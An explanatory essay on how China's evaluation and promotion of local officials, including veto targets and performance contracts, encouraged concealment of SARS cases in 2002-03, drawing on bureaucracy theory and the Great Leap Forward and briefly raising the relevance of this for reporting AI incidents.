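# How China's evaluation of local officials shaped the reporting of SARS, and what it suggests about AI incidents

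## China's levels of government and the SARS outbreak in outline

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was unknown before the outbreak. It appeared in southern China in November 2002 and died out in the summer of 2003. In China it was called atypical pneumonia, both before and after laboratories identified the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), counts 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories. Mainland China had 5,327 of the cases and 349 of the deaths.

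The outbreak was also a political crisis. Officials in Guangdong, the province where the disease began, and in the city of Beijing withheld some of what they knew, and some of what they did report was falsely reassuring. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a volume from an American workshop on the outbreak, attributes much of this to officials' fear that a mishap in their area would give someone an excuse to pass them over for promotion, which led them to distort their reports to superiors. If that is right, the lesson may extend to other organizations in which the people who first see a danger depend for their careers on whoever receives the report. It may apply to AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. But the explanation first has to hold for SARS, and testing it requires knowing who in China reports to whom.

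### Five levels, and two leaders at each

China is a unitary state with five levels of government: centre, province, prefecture, county and township. Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024) counts 31 provincial-level units on the mainland, 333 at the prefectural level, 2,852 counties and 39,862 townships. Villages fall outside the formal hierarchy. That is why the Communist Party could allow direct village elections in the 1980s without setting a precedent for the levels above, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System*, a 2013 briefing for the US Congress.

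Guangdong is a province that had about 85 million people at the time of SARS. Foshan, Heyuan and the provincial capital, Guangzhou, are cities one level down. Beijing is also a city, but it ranks as a province and reports directly to the central government. Journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the national government. This is confusing in the case of SARS, because the city government hid cases from the Party's national leadership (the Party centre), which was in the same city.

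Each level has a Party committee and a government, and so two leading cadres at the top. A cadre is an official of the party-state, and a leading cadre heads a Party committee, a government or a department. The Party secretary runs the committee, which makes policy, and the governor, mayor, county head or township head runs the government, which carries it out. The Party secretary has the greater authority. In a province, according to Asia Society, the governor sits on the Party's standing committee as a deputy to the Party secretary, who makes the final decisions. Both hold the same rank as a minister in the national government, which turned out to matter for public health.

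The Party chooses the heads of local governments and local legislatures confirm them, although the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments* (1979) says the legislatures elect them by secret ballot, as a rule with one more candidate than there are posts. In practice, each level picks the leaders of the level below. Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) drew on some 150 interviews with cadres and entrepreneurs in prosperous coastal counties between 1996 and 1999. She found that Party committees appoint, promote, transfer and dismiss senior personnel one level down, and that each level is accountable to the one above it. The county's Party organization evaluates the township's Party secretary and township head every year. At the provincial level, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Party's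 central Organization Department manages the careers of all Party secretaries and governors, and moves them between provinces so that they do not build a regional power base.

The *nomenklatura*, which China adopted from the Soviet Union, consists of lists of the posts that each Party committee fills and lists of the people in reserve for them. John Burns, a political scientist in Hong Kong who studied the system in the 1980s, thought it was arguably the Party's main instrument of control over the country's institutions.

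A township head answers to the county, a county head to the prefecture, and a governor to the Party centre. Each superior controls the subordinate's bonus and next job, but learns about the subordinate's area largely from what the subordinate chooses to report. Inspectors help less than one might expect because, as Edin notes, the local offices of the monitoring agencies work under the leadership of the governments they are supposed to watch.

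### Why a health bureau answered to the local government first

Health bureaus had the same difficulty, because a provincial health bureau answers to both the provincial government and the Ministry of Health in the capital. The National People's Congress wrote this dual leadership into the organic law. Under the 2004 amendment, a provincial department is subject to the "unified leadership" of the provincial government and the "operational guidance or leadership" of the corresponding national ministry. Prefectures and counties have the same arrangement, with the health department of the level above in place of the ministry. The amendment was made a year after the outbreak, but descriptions of how the bureaus behaved in 2003 fit its wording well.

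When the ministry and the provincial government want different things from a provincial health bureau, the provincial government tends to prevail because it controls the bureau's funding and promotions. According to the Institute of Medicine, provincial governments set the size of their health bureaus, chose the staff and supplied the money. Under the organic law, the governor nominates the heads of departments and the standing committee of the provincial legislature appoints them. The province then reports the appointment to the next level up "for the record", and the article gives the ministry no say. The Congressional Research Service finds that heads of local bureaus in all fields of government usually put the provincial leaders' interests first, not least because those leaders control personnel assignments. Edin found a shift in the same direction at the bottom of the hierarchy, where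 township leaders had taken over the evaluation of specialized staff from the county departments in charge of each field.

The Ministry of Health could not simply overrule a province, either. Chinese bodies of equal rank cannot issue binding orders to each other, and a province has the same rank as a ministry. The ministry mostly issued guidance, which took effect if the territorial government acquiesced. The minister in 2003 was an ordinary member of the Party's Central Committee with no seat on the Politburo, its inner leadership, so he had little personal influence. The ministry also did not control all of Beijing's hospitals. The army ran 16 of the 175, and the Institute of Medicine reports that these withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until the middle of April. The career worries of mayors and governors played no part in that withholding.

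The route of a case report in Guangdong shows how dual leadership worked in practice. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) describes the rules in force from early February 2003. A hospital telephoned the local centre for disease control as soon as it had a probable case, and the local centre forwarded the report electronically to the provincial centre the same day. The process was quick but entirely internal to the province, since the provincial government's Health Bureau directed all public health services and most of the hospitals. China began to build a system for hospitals to report suspected SARS cases directly to the ministry only after the outbreak.

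A later example from another field suggests how such an arrangement can affect reported numbers. In *Chinese-Style Decentralization and Health System Reform*, Hipgrave, Guo and colleagues (2012) point out that those who report social statistics in China are accountable mostly to local government and only weakly to the ministry concerned. County authorities, who had family planning commitments to meet, reported a total of about 13 million births a year, while national vaccination authorities put the same year's births at more than 16 million. The county figure erred in the direction that suited the counties, though this does not prove that officials lied, since families may also have hidden children from them.

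### The course of the outbreak

The first known SARS patient was a 45-year-old administrator and village head in Foshan who fell ill on 16 November 2002. Nobody reported him as a SARS case at the time because the disease was still unknown. Xu and colleagues explain that investigators found him later by searching through old cases. That date is much too early for the start of the cover-up, though it is often used to mark the start of both the cover-up and the epidemic. Health workers in Guangdong noticed a strange disease around the middle of December, and an investigation began after 2 January, when two patients in Heyuan were found to have infected hospital staff.

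Guangdong's epidemic peaked in the first week of February, at about 55 new cases a day. Beijing's epidemic came later and was larger. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) dates its start to 5 March and its peak to the second half of April, when hospitals admitted more than 100 probable cases on several days. The Institute of Medicine and the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* (2004) give the fullest outlines of the political events. They disagree on small points, such as whether it was on 25 or 27 March that the government first admitted the disease had spread beyond Guangdong, but they give the same sequence of events. WHO set a firm date for the end of the outbreak, which the American health agency CDC relayed in July 2003.

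| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | First known patient falls ill in Foshan, Guangdong | Xu and colleagues |
| 20 January 2003 | Experts from the Ministry of Health arrive in Guangzhou | Institute of Medicine |
| 11 February | Guangdong's health officials announce 305 cases to the press | Institute of Medicine |
| 5 March | Beijing's outbreak begins | Liang and colleagues |
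| 12 March | WHO issues a global alert | Xu and colleagues |
| 20 April | Policy reversal: the government admits to 339 confirmed cases in Beijing, where it had reported 37, and removes the health minister and the city's mayor | Congressional Research Service |
| 24 June | WHO lifts its advice against travel to Beijing | Institute of Medicine |
| 5 July | WHO announces that all known transmission between people has ceased | CDC |

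If the ministry's experts were in Guangzhou on 20 January, part of the central government knew of the outbreak three weeks before the public did. However, according to a chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, the Guangdong government did not inform the central government until 8 February. Both can be true, because the news may have travelled early between health officials and reached the central leadership formally, from one government to another, some weeks later. Neither account states this explicitly, but it would not be unusual given the two lines of authority. If so, different parts of the central government learned of the outbreak at different times.

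According to *SARS pandemic exposure impaired early childhood development in China*, Beijing had 47 per cent of the mainland's cases and Guangdong 28 per cent. The same study puts the deaths at 343, six fewer than WHO's figure. All these totals are good enough to give a sense of scale, but they rest on reports from the hierarchy whose reporting is in doubt. They also rest on a symptom-based case definition that, as Liang and colleagues concede, may have included some people who never had the virus.

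SARS spread in hospitals wherever it went, with or without a cover-up. On the mainland 1,002 health workers fell ill, or 19 per cent of cases, while in WHO's table health workers make up 43 per cent of cases in Canada and 41 per cent in Singapore. The number of infected health workers is therefore not a good measure of the harm caused by secrecy, which has to be shown in some other way.

### Superiors, the public and foreign bodies

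"Cover-up" is an imprecise term for what happened in those months, because officials can hide bad news from their superiors, the public, or foreign bodies such as WHO, and can be frank with one of these while misleading another. In January, Guangdong's health officials investigated the disease with experts from the ministry while the local press carried nothing about it. The Institute of Medicine reports that in March, Beijing's city authorities kept the scale of their outbreak from both the public and the Party centre. WHO's experts could not enter Guangdong until 2 April, days after they had reached China, and their access was a matter for the national government at least as much as for any province.

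Officials may have different motives for withholding information from the public, from WHO and from their superiors. Silence toward the public may be plain obedience, since Chinese secrecy rules treated an infectious disease as a state secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorized, announced it. An official who keeps a newspaper quiet on instructions has not deceived any superior. Silence toward WHO protects trade and the country's standing, which are largely national concerns. Silence toward a superior is harder to explain by obedience or national interest, because the superior is entitled to the information and may be the only one with the power to act on it across provincial borders. The superior also decides on the subordinate's promotion, so a theory about career incentives applies first to upward reporting, the passing of information to the level that controls one's career.

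But information that reaches one audience can also reach another. A newspaper story or a WHO inspection can serve as a bypass channel, a way for news to reach the top without passing through the officials it may harm. Local cadres who want to hide a problem from the Party centre therefore have a reason to hide it from journalists and foreigners too. To outsiders, their silence looks the same as obedience to the secrecy rules.

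This makes the career explanation easy to assert but rather hard to test. The test is whether local cadres knew of cases that their superiors did not and, if so, how far fear for their careers kept them from reporting those cases. Evidence that the public heard nothing doesn't settle either question. Doctors' poor understanding of a new disease, the secrecy rules and a badly coordinated health system could each have delayed the news as well.

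## How local officials were scored and promoted before 2003

Fear for their careers could have kept cadres from reporting SARS cases only if an outbreak could damage a career. That depended on how superiors judged their subordinates in the years before 2003. The evidence on this is good for townships, patchy for cities and thin for provinces. The thin evidence for provinces is unfortunate because the leaders who mattered most in 2003 ran a province and a province-level city.

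### From the 1988 guidelines to the 1998 rules

Early in the reform era, the Party began to grade its cadres on more than loyalty. In 1979 its Organization Department named four criteria: integrity, competence, diligence and achievement. In *Brings the Politics Back In*, a dissertation on the promotion of city leaders, Mei (2009) reviewed official documents from the following decades and found that achievement was by far the easiest of the four to measure. The most specific indicator he found for diligence was the attendance rate.

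In 1988 the department issued guidelines for a yearly evaluation of local leading cadres that emphasized achievement. The indicators Edin cites are all economic: industrial output, the output of township and village enterprises, and the taxes and profits sent to higher levels. Each locality could devise its own scoring. In 1992 Hubei, an inland province, adopted a scheme to grade its prefectures' economic results, with industry weighted at 30 per cent, agriculture and public finance at 25 per cent each, and commerce at 20 per cent. For each item, the province divided the result by the target and multiplied the ratio by the item's weight, so a prefecture that exceeded a target could earn extra points.

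In 1993, national regulations applied the four criteria to the new civil service. According to one handbook that Edin cites, achievement should make up 60 to 70 per cent of the evaluation and the other three criteria together 30 to 40 per cent. In practice, the counties she visited differed a good deal in what they measured.

Above the county, the evaluation system was still new when SARS broke out. Su and Tao point out in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* that the 1988 scheme was a trial for county-level leaders, and that the Party moved to extend it to all levels only in 1998. That year's interim rules, the *党政领导干部考核工作暂行规定*, cover Party committees and governments from the county upward, along with those governments' departments, which would include a provincial health bureau. The rules list attention to actual results among their four principles and make evaluations a basis for appointments,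 rewards and punishments. In 2002, each level regularly scored the officials below it, and bonuses and, at least on paper, promotion depended on the scores.

### One year in a township

Edin's fieldwork in 12 counties of Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang gives the fullest picture of how the system worked. Each year, the county drew up a plan for economic and social development and used it to set targets for each township. The township's two leading cadres, the township head and the Party secretary, then signed performance contracts listing the targets they were personally responsible for. Separate contracts covered industry, agriculture, tax collection, family planning and social order. The township head usually signed for the economy, and the Party secretary for matters closer to the Party, such as social order.

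In one fast-growing Shandong township, the industrial contract for 1997 required output of 700 million yuan (about 85 million US dollars), sales of 830 million yuan and profits of 54 million. It also listed two investment projects, one of them a plant to make 8,000 tons of fire-resistant brick. These were hard targets, which were binding and measurable and weighed heavily in the score. Soft targets carried little weight or were hard to measure, and a leader could neglect them without much harm.

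Failing a veto target cancelled everything else the township had achieved that year, a rule officials called the "one-vote veto". Family planning had veto status from the mid-1980s and social order from 1991, according to Mei, and Edin found both in every area she studied. Each county decided what counted as a breach of social order. One county in Zhejiang listed three events: embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence in which somebody died, and a demonstration of more than 50 people. Counties could also add their own veto targets, and one added cremation to keep graves from using up land.

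Vetoes were common outside the rich coastal counties too. Zhao surveyed 20 townships in ten provinces, many of them inland, and found a veto on family planning in all 20, on public security in 18 and on government revenue in four. The survey is undated, but the townships were still collecting taxes from farmers, so it must predate 2006.

At the end of the year the county's Party organization department added up the results. Village leaders and managers of township enterprises also met to rate the two leaders anonymously, though their opinions served mainly as reference. The county then graded individual officials and ranked the townships against each other. One Zhejiang county graded 59 officials excellent, 292 competent, four basically competent and two incompetent. With so few low grades, the grading can't have worried many officials. The ranking probably mattered more, because that county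 praised the top 15 per cent of its cadres and shamed the bottom 5 per cent at a large public meeting.

Bonuses depended on the township's rank, but the sums were moderate. In one county in southern Jiangsu, one of the richest parts of the country, ordinary cadres in a middle-ranking township received 4,600 yuan for 1995 and their leaders received 5,980 (30 per cent more). Leaders of the top township received 8,580 yuan, which was 2,600 more than leaders in the middle-ranking one. In a poor county in Shanxi, the top-ranked township won 3,000 yuan for its whole government, which spent the money on public expenses.

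Promotion was the larger prize, but it depended less on the score. The 1993 regulations required two years of excellent grades or three of at least competent ones, which nearly everyone in the Zhejiang county would have had. Promotion then followed a separate procedure, which the Party set out in 1995. To fill the top post in a prefecture, perhaps a hundred local insiders suggested candidates, the provincial organization department vetted them, and the provincial Party committee chose one for the prefecture's congress to approve. Su and Tao stress that no Party regulation on promotion has ever required a high rating. A good score helped an official's case, but he still needed his superiors' support.

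Citizens' letters of complaint were the county's one source of information that did not depend on township leaders. Edin cites a study in which 80 per cent of the clues about misconduct by cadres came from such letters. But counties also scored township leaders on complaints. In one Zhejiang county, leaders lost marks if more than 15 per cent of complaints went to a higher office. In one Shandong county, problems with complaint letters counted as a breach of social order and could trigger the veto. Township leaders therefore had a strong reason to discourage the letters.

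### How a veto cancelled a good score

The township in this example and its figures are invented. The formula is the one Hubei used, and the veto comes from the Zhejiang county Edin studied.

| Target | Type | Weight | In the contract | Achieved | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Hard | 40 | 500 million yuan | 600 million yuan | 48 |
| Taxes sent to the county | Hard | 30 | 20 million yuan | 22 million yuan | 33 |
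| Farm income per head | Hard | 20 | 3,000 yuan | 3,000 yuan | 20 |
| Schools and clinics repaired | Soft | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | | | 106 |

A neighbouring township that met every target exactly has 100 points and ranks lower. The leaders of the first township did only half the repairs they had promised, but they lost five points for this and gained eight by exceeding their output target. Then, in December, 60 people demonstrate outside the first township's offices over unpaid wages, and its 106 points no longer count. The township cannot become an "advanced unit", and the leader responsible cannot become an "advanced leader". According to Zhao, the leaders also lose their chance of promotion and part of their pay. The neighbour with 100 points now ranks above the first township, and so does a township with 80.

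If only 50 people had turned up, the score would have stood. A fifty-first demonstrator hurts the leaders more than any amount of extra output could help them, and the penalty depends on someone's count of the demonstrators. Township officials complained to Zhao that vetoes led directly to falsification. A journalist at the state news agency Xinhua told Mei that social stability is like the 1 at the front of a number and everything else is a 0 after it, so the zeros are worth nothing without the 1.

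But Zhao also heard that assessment results could depend on a township's relations with its assessors, and that senior leaders could easily change the results. Some vetoes were therefore presumably negotiable. However, a leader who relied on a superior's goodwill to escape a veto had, if anything, more reason to avoid embarrassing that superior.

### What the contracts said about infectious disease

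The available evidence does not show that local officials were scored on health, apart from family planning, where the target was a birth rate. Edin lists no other health field in the contracts, and Zhao's survey mentions no health target. Both sources give only examples, so a clause on epidemics may have existed somewhere. The Hubei scheme has no health item either, but it covered only economic results.

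Later documents make it unlikely that a heavily weighted disease target existed before 2003 and went unrecorded. In 2006, three years after SARS, the Organization Department published twelve groups of indicators for local leaders. Mei's summary of them includes fiscal revenue, farmland and investment in research, but not public health. National guidance from 2009 did include health and hygiene. According to Su and Tao, a district in Shandong that scored its townships in 2017 gave health services 10 points out of 1,000 and attracting business and investment 100. Zuo (2015), in *Promoting City Leaders*, examined 69 local regulations and found that some cities had come to give welfare more weight in their evaluations, but they did so in response to a change in national priorities that mostly came after the outbreak.

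An outbreak could therefore hurt a local leader's score only indirectly. It might keep customers and investors away and so hurt his results on the hard targets, or it might cause panic, and a crowd outside a pharmacy could be treated as a breach of social order. Either effect would give him reason to keep an outbreak quiet, particularly from the public. Pneumonia cases did not themselves lower his score, and no contract that Edin describes rewarded him for warning the county early.

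### How far the township evidence reaches

None of these contracts bound the leaders of Guangdong and Beijing in 2003. Su and Tao find that numerical scoring was common in townships and rarer in counties and cities, and they find no evidence of it for provincial leaders. In 2006, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where Edin did much of her research, still did not apply the evaluation system to the leaders of their cities. Within Zhejiang, the city of Wenzhou scored its county leaders, but Hangzhou did not. Officials of the central Organization Department have admitted that they basically disregarded assessment results when they promoted provincial leaders.

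There is no good reason to think that the governor of Guangdong or the mayor of Beijing had a scorecard that deducted a set number of points for an outbreak like SARS. The heads of cities such as Foshan and Heyuan may have had one, since practice differed so much between provinces, but this is a guess. Provincial leaders still depended on the Party centre for their next post. The centre cared about growth and stability as much as county governments did, and it could weigh a mishap as heavily as it liked.

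### Whether growth decided promotion

Many accounts of Chinese local government rely on the theory of a promotion tournament, in which officials of the same rank compete for promotion on measured results, chiefly economic growth. The best-known evidence is from Li and Zhou (2005), who found that provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted. If they were right, anything that slowed a province's growth relative to others, such as news of an epidemic, would have hurt its governor's chances of promotion even without a scorecard.

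Pang, Keng and Zhang, in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, counted almost 3,000 citations of Li and Zhou's study in English by January 2022, and nearly twice as many in Chinese. But later studies have mostly failed to confirm the result. Tao and colleagues (2010) found no effect of growth on the promotion of provincial leaders, and attributed earlier positive results largely to data errors and badly specified models. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found that growth made no difference to officials' rank within the Party's Central Committee, but that officials who shared a workplace, home town or college with the Party's general secretary ranked higher. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) found that performance affected promotion in counties but not in prefectures or provinces. Wiebe (2020) came to the same conclusion after repeating several of the published tests. Sheng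 (2022) found an effect for provinces, but only while Jiang Zemin led the Party.

| Study | Leaders | Years | Did growth help promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provinces | 1979–1995 | Yes |
| Tao and colleagues | Provinces | 1979–2002 | No |
| Shih, Adolph and Liu | Central Committee | 1982–2002 | No |
| Mei | Prefectures in Zhejiang and Hubei | 1983–2006 | Growth rate in Zhejiang, size of economy in Hubei |
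| Landry, Lü and Duan | Provinces, prefectures, counties | 1999–2007 | Only in counties |
| Wiebe | Provinces, prefectures, counties | 1979–2012, varying by level | Only in counties |
| Sheng | Provinces | 1978–2018 | Only under Jiang |
| Su and Tao | Provinces | 1978–2020 | No |

Growth and personal ties are hard to separate. A patron in the capital can send money or favourable policies to a protégé's province, which then grows faster, so the protégé's promotion looks like a reward for growth. Able people may also be better at both running an economy and making powerful friends. Su and Tao try to separate these effects by following the same provincial leaders as the top leadership changes. When Hu Jintao took over from Jiang, a governor who had once worked alongside Hu gained a tie to the top leader without becoming any more capable. In this comparison, a work tie to the top leader raises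 the chance of promotion in a given year by about 17 percentage points, when the average chance is around 10 per cent. Growth has no detectable effect. They concede that having worked in the same place is a crude measure of patronage, but the error should make the effect of ties look smaller than it is.

The years just before 2003 matter most for SARS, and studies of those years contradict each other. Sheng finds that economic growth helped provincial leaders win promotion under Jiang. Su and Tao look at Jiang's years separately and find no significant effect, and their estimate is negative. On balance, the evidence for a promotion tournament based on growth is weak for provincial leaders and much stronger for county leaders. Whether the governors of 2003 were in such a tournament is unsettled.

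*The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found that provinces rewarded mayors for reported rather than actual success in family planning, which was a veto target. Mayors who reported slower population growth were promoted more often. A reported rate lower by one per thousand raised the chance of promotion by 10 per cent, about as much as a 7 per cent increase in GDP. But when the same mayors' results were measured with census data, the better performers had no advantage. Mayors also reported higher rates in years when the central government audited the figures, which suggests that they understated them in other years.

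### What an official had to believe

Pang and colleagues argue against the whole literature on the promotion tournament that incentives work through what people expect, whatever a regression finds decades later. An official who wants to rise can work for results, cultivate a patron or pay a bribe, and he will choose according to his own prospects. They tested whether leaders of prefecture-level cities spent and borrowed more between 2000 and 2015 when competition for promotion gave them more reason to, and found no significant effect. This counts against the idea that ambition drove China's growth. It is weaker evidence against the idea that ambition kept officials silent, because leaving a paragraph out of a report doesn't require the years of effort and borrowed money needed to build an industrial zone.

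A local leader who doubted that growth won promotions could still keep quiet about an outbreak for the sake of his career if he believed that a visible mishap could lose him one. That belief assumes less and has better support. Su and Tao, who reject the tournament theory altogether, say the evaluation system penalized poor performers more than it picked out good ones. In their account, poor ratings from colleagues could rule a candidate out, while excellent ratings guaranteed him nothing. Even if ties to a patron decided most promotions, a mishap could still matter, since it would embarrass the patron and give his rivals an argument. But a leader with a powerful enough patron may have felt safe whatever he reported.

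Chinese cadres were seldom demoted, according to Mei, so a mishap usually meant a missed promotion. Age limits made that hard to recover from. A cadre had to be running a prefecture before he was 55 to have a realistic chance of reaching provincial rank. A leader of 53 who was passed over might not get another chance, while one close to retirement, with no promotion within reach, had little left to lose.

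Finally, he had to expect that his superiors would not find out another way. If they heard about the outbreak from a hospital, a newspaper or the ministry, they would also learn that he had failed to report it. The risk depended on how many other ways the news could reach them, and on whether they punished officials for concealing an event or only for the event itself. The vetoes that Edin describes applied to events, and she mentions no penalty for failing to report them.

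## Why bad news gets lost on its way up a hierarchy

Officials outside China also hide bad news from the people who promote them. Economists began to explain this behaviour in the 1960s, often with American government departments in mind, and much of what they wrote applies well to the township contracts.

### Loss from one level to the next

Gordon Tullock, an American economist who published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965, gave two reasons why reports become less accurate as they move up a hierarchy. The first is error. He compared the process to the children's game "whispering down the lane" and argued, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, that error grows exponentially with the number of people who pass a message on. The second is self-interest. As Mises Wire, a libertarian website, summarizes his argument, officials get ahead by pleasing their superiors, who may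 not like the truth. Error can make an outbreak sound better or worse than it is, but self-interest mainly leads officials to remove bad news, and those at each level can remove more of it.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, turned this into a general hypothesis. He argued that officials inevitably distort what they relay upwards, and that in many common conditions the distortions add up as the number of levels grows. The people at the top would then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs did not test these hypotheses in the paper. He meant them to apply very widely, and his examples of bureaus include the Catholic Church, the US State Department and the Chinese Communist army.

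Downs also distinguished officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want security and an easy life. A leader close to retirement has no promotion left to lose, but if he is a conserver, he may still keep quiet to avoid the trouble a report would bring. Downs also described officials who are loyal to a policy, an organization or the nation, and some of them will presumably report bad news even when doing so hurts them.

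Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employee has several tasks and his employer can measure only some of them, a large reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test, and a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, a county that rewarded industrial output and tax revenue, which were hard targets, gave its township leaders little reason to spend effort on early warnings. The county could not easily have rewarded warnings as well, because to score them it would have needed to know how many there should have been. But the model mainly predicts that officials will neglect problems rather than hide them.

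Ronald Wintrobe, an economist who wrote about dictatorship in the 1990s, considered this problem from the ruler's side. A ruler who can punish anyone for unwelcome remarks will hear few of them. He cannot tell whether his subordinates support him or only fear him, and the more power he has over them, the less he can learn from their assurances. Wintrobe was mostly concerned with political loyalty, but a ruler has the same difficulty learning about harvests and diseases.

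### When concealment pays

The official's choice comes down to a comparison. Let C be the career cost of reporting a bad event, K the cost to him if he conceals it and his superiors find out, and p the chance that they do. If he cares only about his career, he conceals the event when

p × K < C

The numbers below are invented, and the units don't matter.

| C (cost of reporting) | K (cost if exposed) | p (chance of exposure) | p × K | What he does |
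|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | Conceals |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | Reports |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | Conceals |

At first, the official faces a certain penalty of 10 if he reports the event, and a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 40 if he conceals it, which averages 8. He therefore conceals it. His superiors then raise the penalty for concealment, K, to 100, which raises the average to 20, and he reports. Later they also raise the penalty for the event itself, C, to 100, perhaps by making it a veto target. Concealment still carries an average penalty of only 20, so he conceals again. To get him to report, his superiors would now have to raise K above 500 or find out about far more of what he hides.

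Punishing officials for an outbreak discourages them from reporting it, whereas punishing them for concealment encourages reporting. A heavy penalty for outbreaks may persuade a mayor to spend more on clinics beforehand, but once an outbreak has begun, the same penalty gives him a reason to hide it.

The last row of the table roughly matches the township vetoes, which apparently carried no extra penalty for concealment. C and K are equal in that row, so an official who is found out loses the same amount as he would have by confessing. Unless exposure is certain, he does better to say nothing.

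The year after SARS, Yang Zhaohui, a scholar of Party history, described the choice in similar terms. Yang said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark* that local officials did not know whether to tell the truth or lie, since both were risky, and that they "increasingly have to figure out which risk is greater".

The formula leaves out a lot, including the official's sense of duty and the help he could get by reporting. A county head who thinks people will die if he keeps quiet may report an outbreak whatever the consequences for himself, and a superior who hears of it can send doctors and money. The official also has to guess all three quantities in the formula, and he may guess badly.

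For an epidemic, the most serious omission is time. A small outbreak may die out on its own without anyone hearing of it. If it grows, it becomes harder to hide, which raises p, and the penalty for having hidden it increases, which raises K. But C rises too, because after three weeks the official has to report both the outbreak and his silence. He can end up concealing an outbreak he would have reported on the first day if he had known how it would turn out. Meanwhile the harm to everyone else grows, but it affects his calculation only to the extent that his superiors later hold him responsible for it.

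### Four ways to hide an outbreak

Suppose a county hospital has ten patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The county head can delay telling the prefecture by waiting for another week of tests. He can omit the patients from his usual report. He can reclassify them as ordinary pneumonia cases, or as suspected cases when only confirmed ones count, so that every patient still appears somewhere in the records. Or he can falsify the report by writing that there are two patients.

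Delay is the easiest to excuse, since a careful official also waits for tests. Officials can defend reclassification on technical grounds if the disease is new and vaguely defined. Falsification leaves a wrong number on a document with somebody's name on it, so K is usually higher, and officials will probably try the other methods first.

Officials cannot always hide bad news by leaving it out. A county head who must report births or the grain harvest every year has to give a figure, and if the true one is dangerous to report, he has a strong reason to invent another. If the bad news is a disease that nobody has asked about, he can just omit it. Omission is also harder to prove afterwards, because statisticians can check a series of false figures for signs of manipulation but have little to examine when an official wrote nothing.

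### Four handovers and a bypass channel

China has five levels of government, so news from a township must be passed up four times to reach the Party centre. If each level independently passes on bad news with a probability of 0.8, the probability that it reaches the centre is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The centre would then miss more than half of the bad news even though every level is fairly honest.

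The centre hears more if it also has a bypass channel, such as a journalist who gets such stories through half the time, independently of the officials. It then stays ignorant only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30 per cent, so it hears the news 70 per cent of the time. Without the journalist, each of the four levels would have to pass on about 92 per cent of its bad news to do as well. Downs likewise argued that leaders need duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to check how far the official reports are distorted. The journalist may also make the officials more honest, because he raises p for all of them.

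The length of the chain can explain only part of the loss. Beijing's city government reports directly to the centre, so on these assumptions its bad news should get through 80 per cent of the time. If it gets through less often, the cause lies in the incentives at that one handover.

The calculation also assumes that each level decides separately, but neighbouring levels often have a common interest. A county whose own score suffers from a township's disaster has the same reason to hide it as the township. If the two collude, the official most likely to discover the concealment has agreed not to look, and p falls. If collusion cuts the chance of passing the news on from 0.8 to 0.5 at two of the four handovers, the centre hears of it only 16 per cent of the time. Collusion can also disable the bypass channel. If a journalist can publish only what officials were going to report anyway, the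 centre's chance of hearing the news in the first example drops from 70 per cent back to 41.

The sociologist Xueguang Zhou found that collusion between Chinese local officials and their immediate superiors was open and routine. In *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, a commentary on Zhou's work, O'Brien (2009) goes further and argues that the country could not be governed without it. The central government issues more orders than anyone could carry out, attaches strong incentives to them and inspects often. Local officials and their supervisors respond by moving money between budget lines and covering for each other. O'Brien thinks the central government has long known this and runs periodic campaigns to limit collusion, without expecting to end it. Some of the collusion even does good, because it lets officials get the job done.

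This helps correct the picture of a central government deceived by dishonest localities, but it also makes the problem of epidemics harder. Officials who are used to covering for each other over budget problems can do the same over an outbreak, and the central government cannot easily tell which of the two they are hiding.

### The Great Leap Forward

The Party had already lived through a far worse failure of upward reporting. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years and to move its farmers into communes. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16 and 30 million people according to the estimates cited by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*. (This Zhou is Li-An Zhou, who also co-wrote the best-known study of the promotion tournament.)

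Local officials competed to report record harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes per hectare. By September the record for rice, claimed in Guangdong, stood at about 450 tonnes per hectare, an absurd figure. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures overstated that year's harvest. Jilin exaggerated by 13 per cent, Sichuan by 100 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent, so Shandong reported about four times what its farmers had grown. Officials had seen Henan's sceptical leader, Pan Fusheng, lose his post and Mao's supporter Ke Qingshi rise to the Politburo.

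The central government knew that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tons, or 375 million at the very worst. It was about 200 million. In a theoretical model by Prendergast (1993), a supervisor who knows that his subordinates tell him what he wants to hear can correct for it, so his decisions are not systematically biased. Tan's correction was much too small, and even the right overall correction would not have shown him where people were going hungry, because some provinces exaggerated much more than others.

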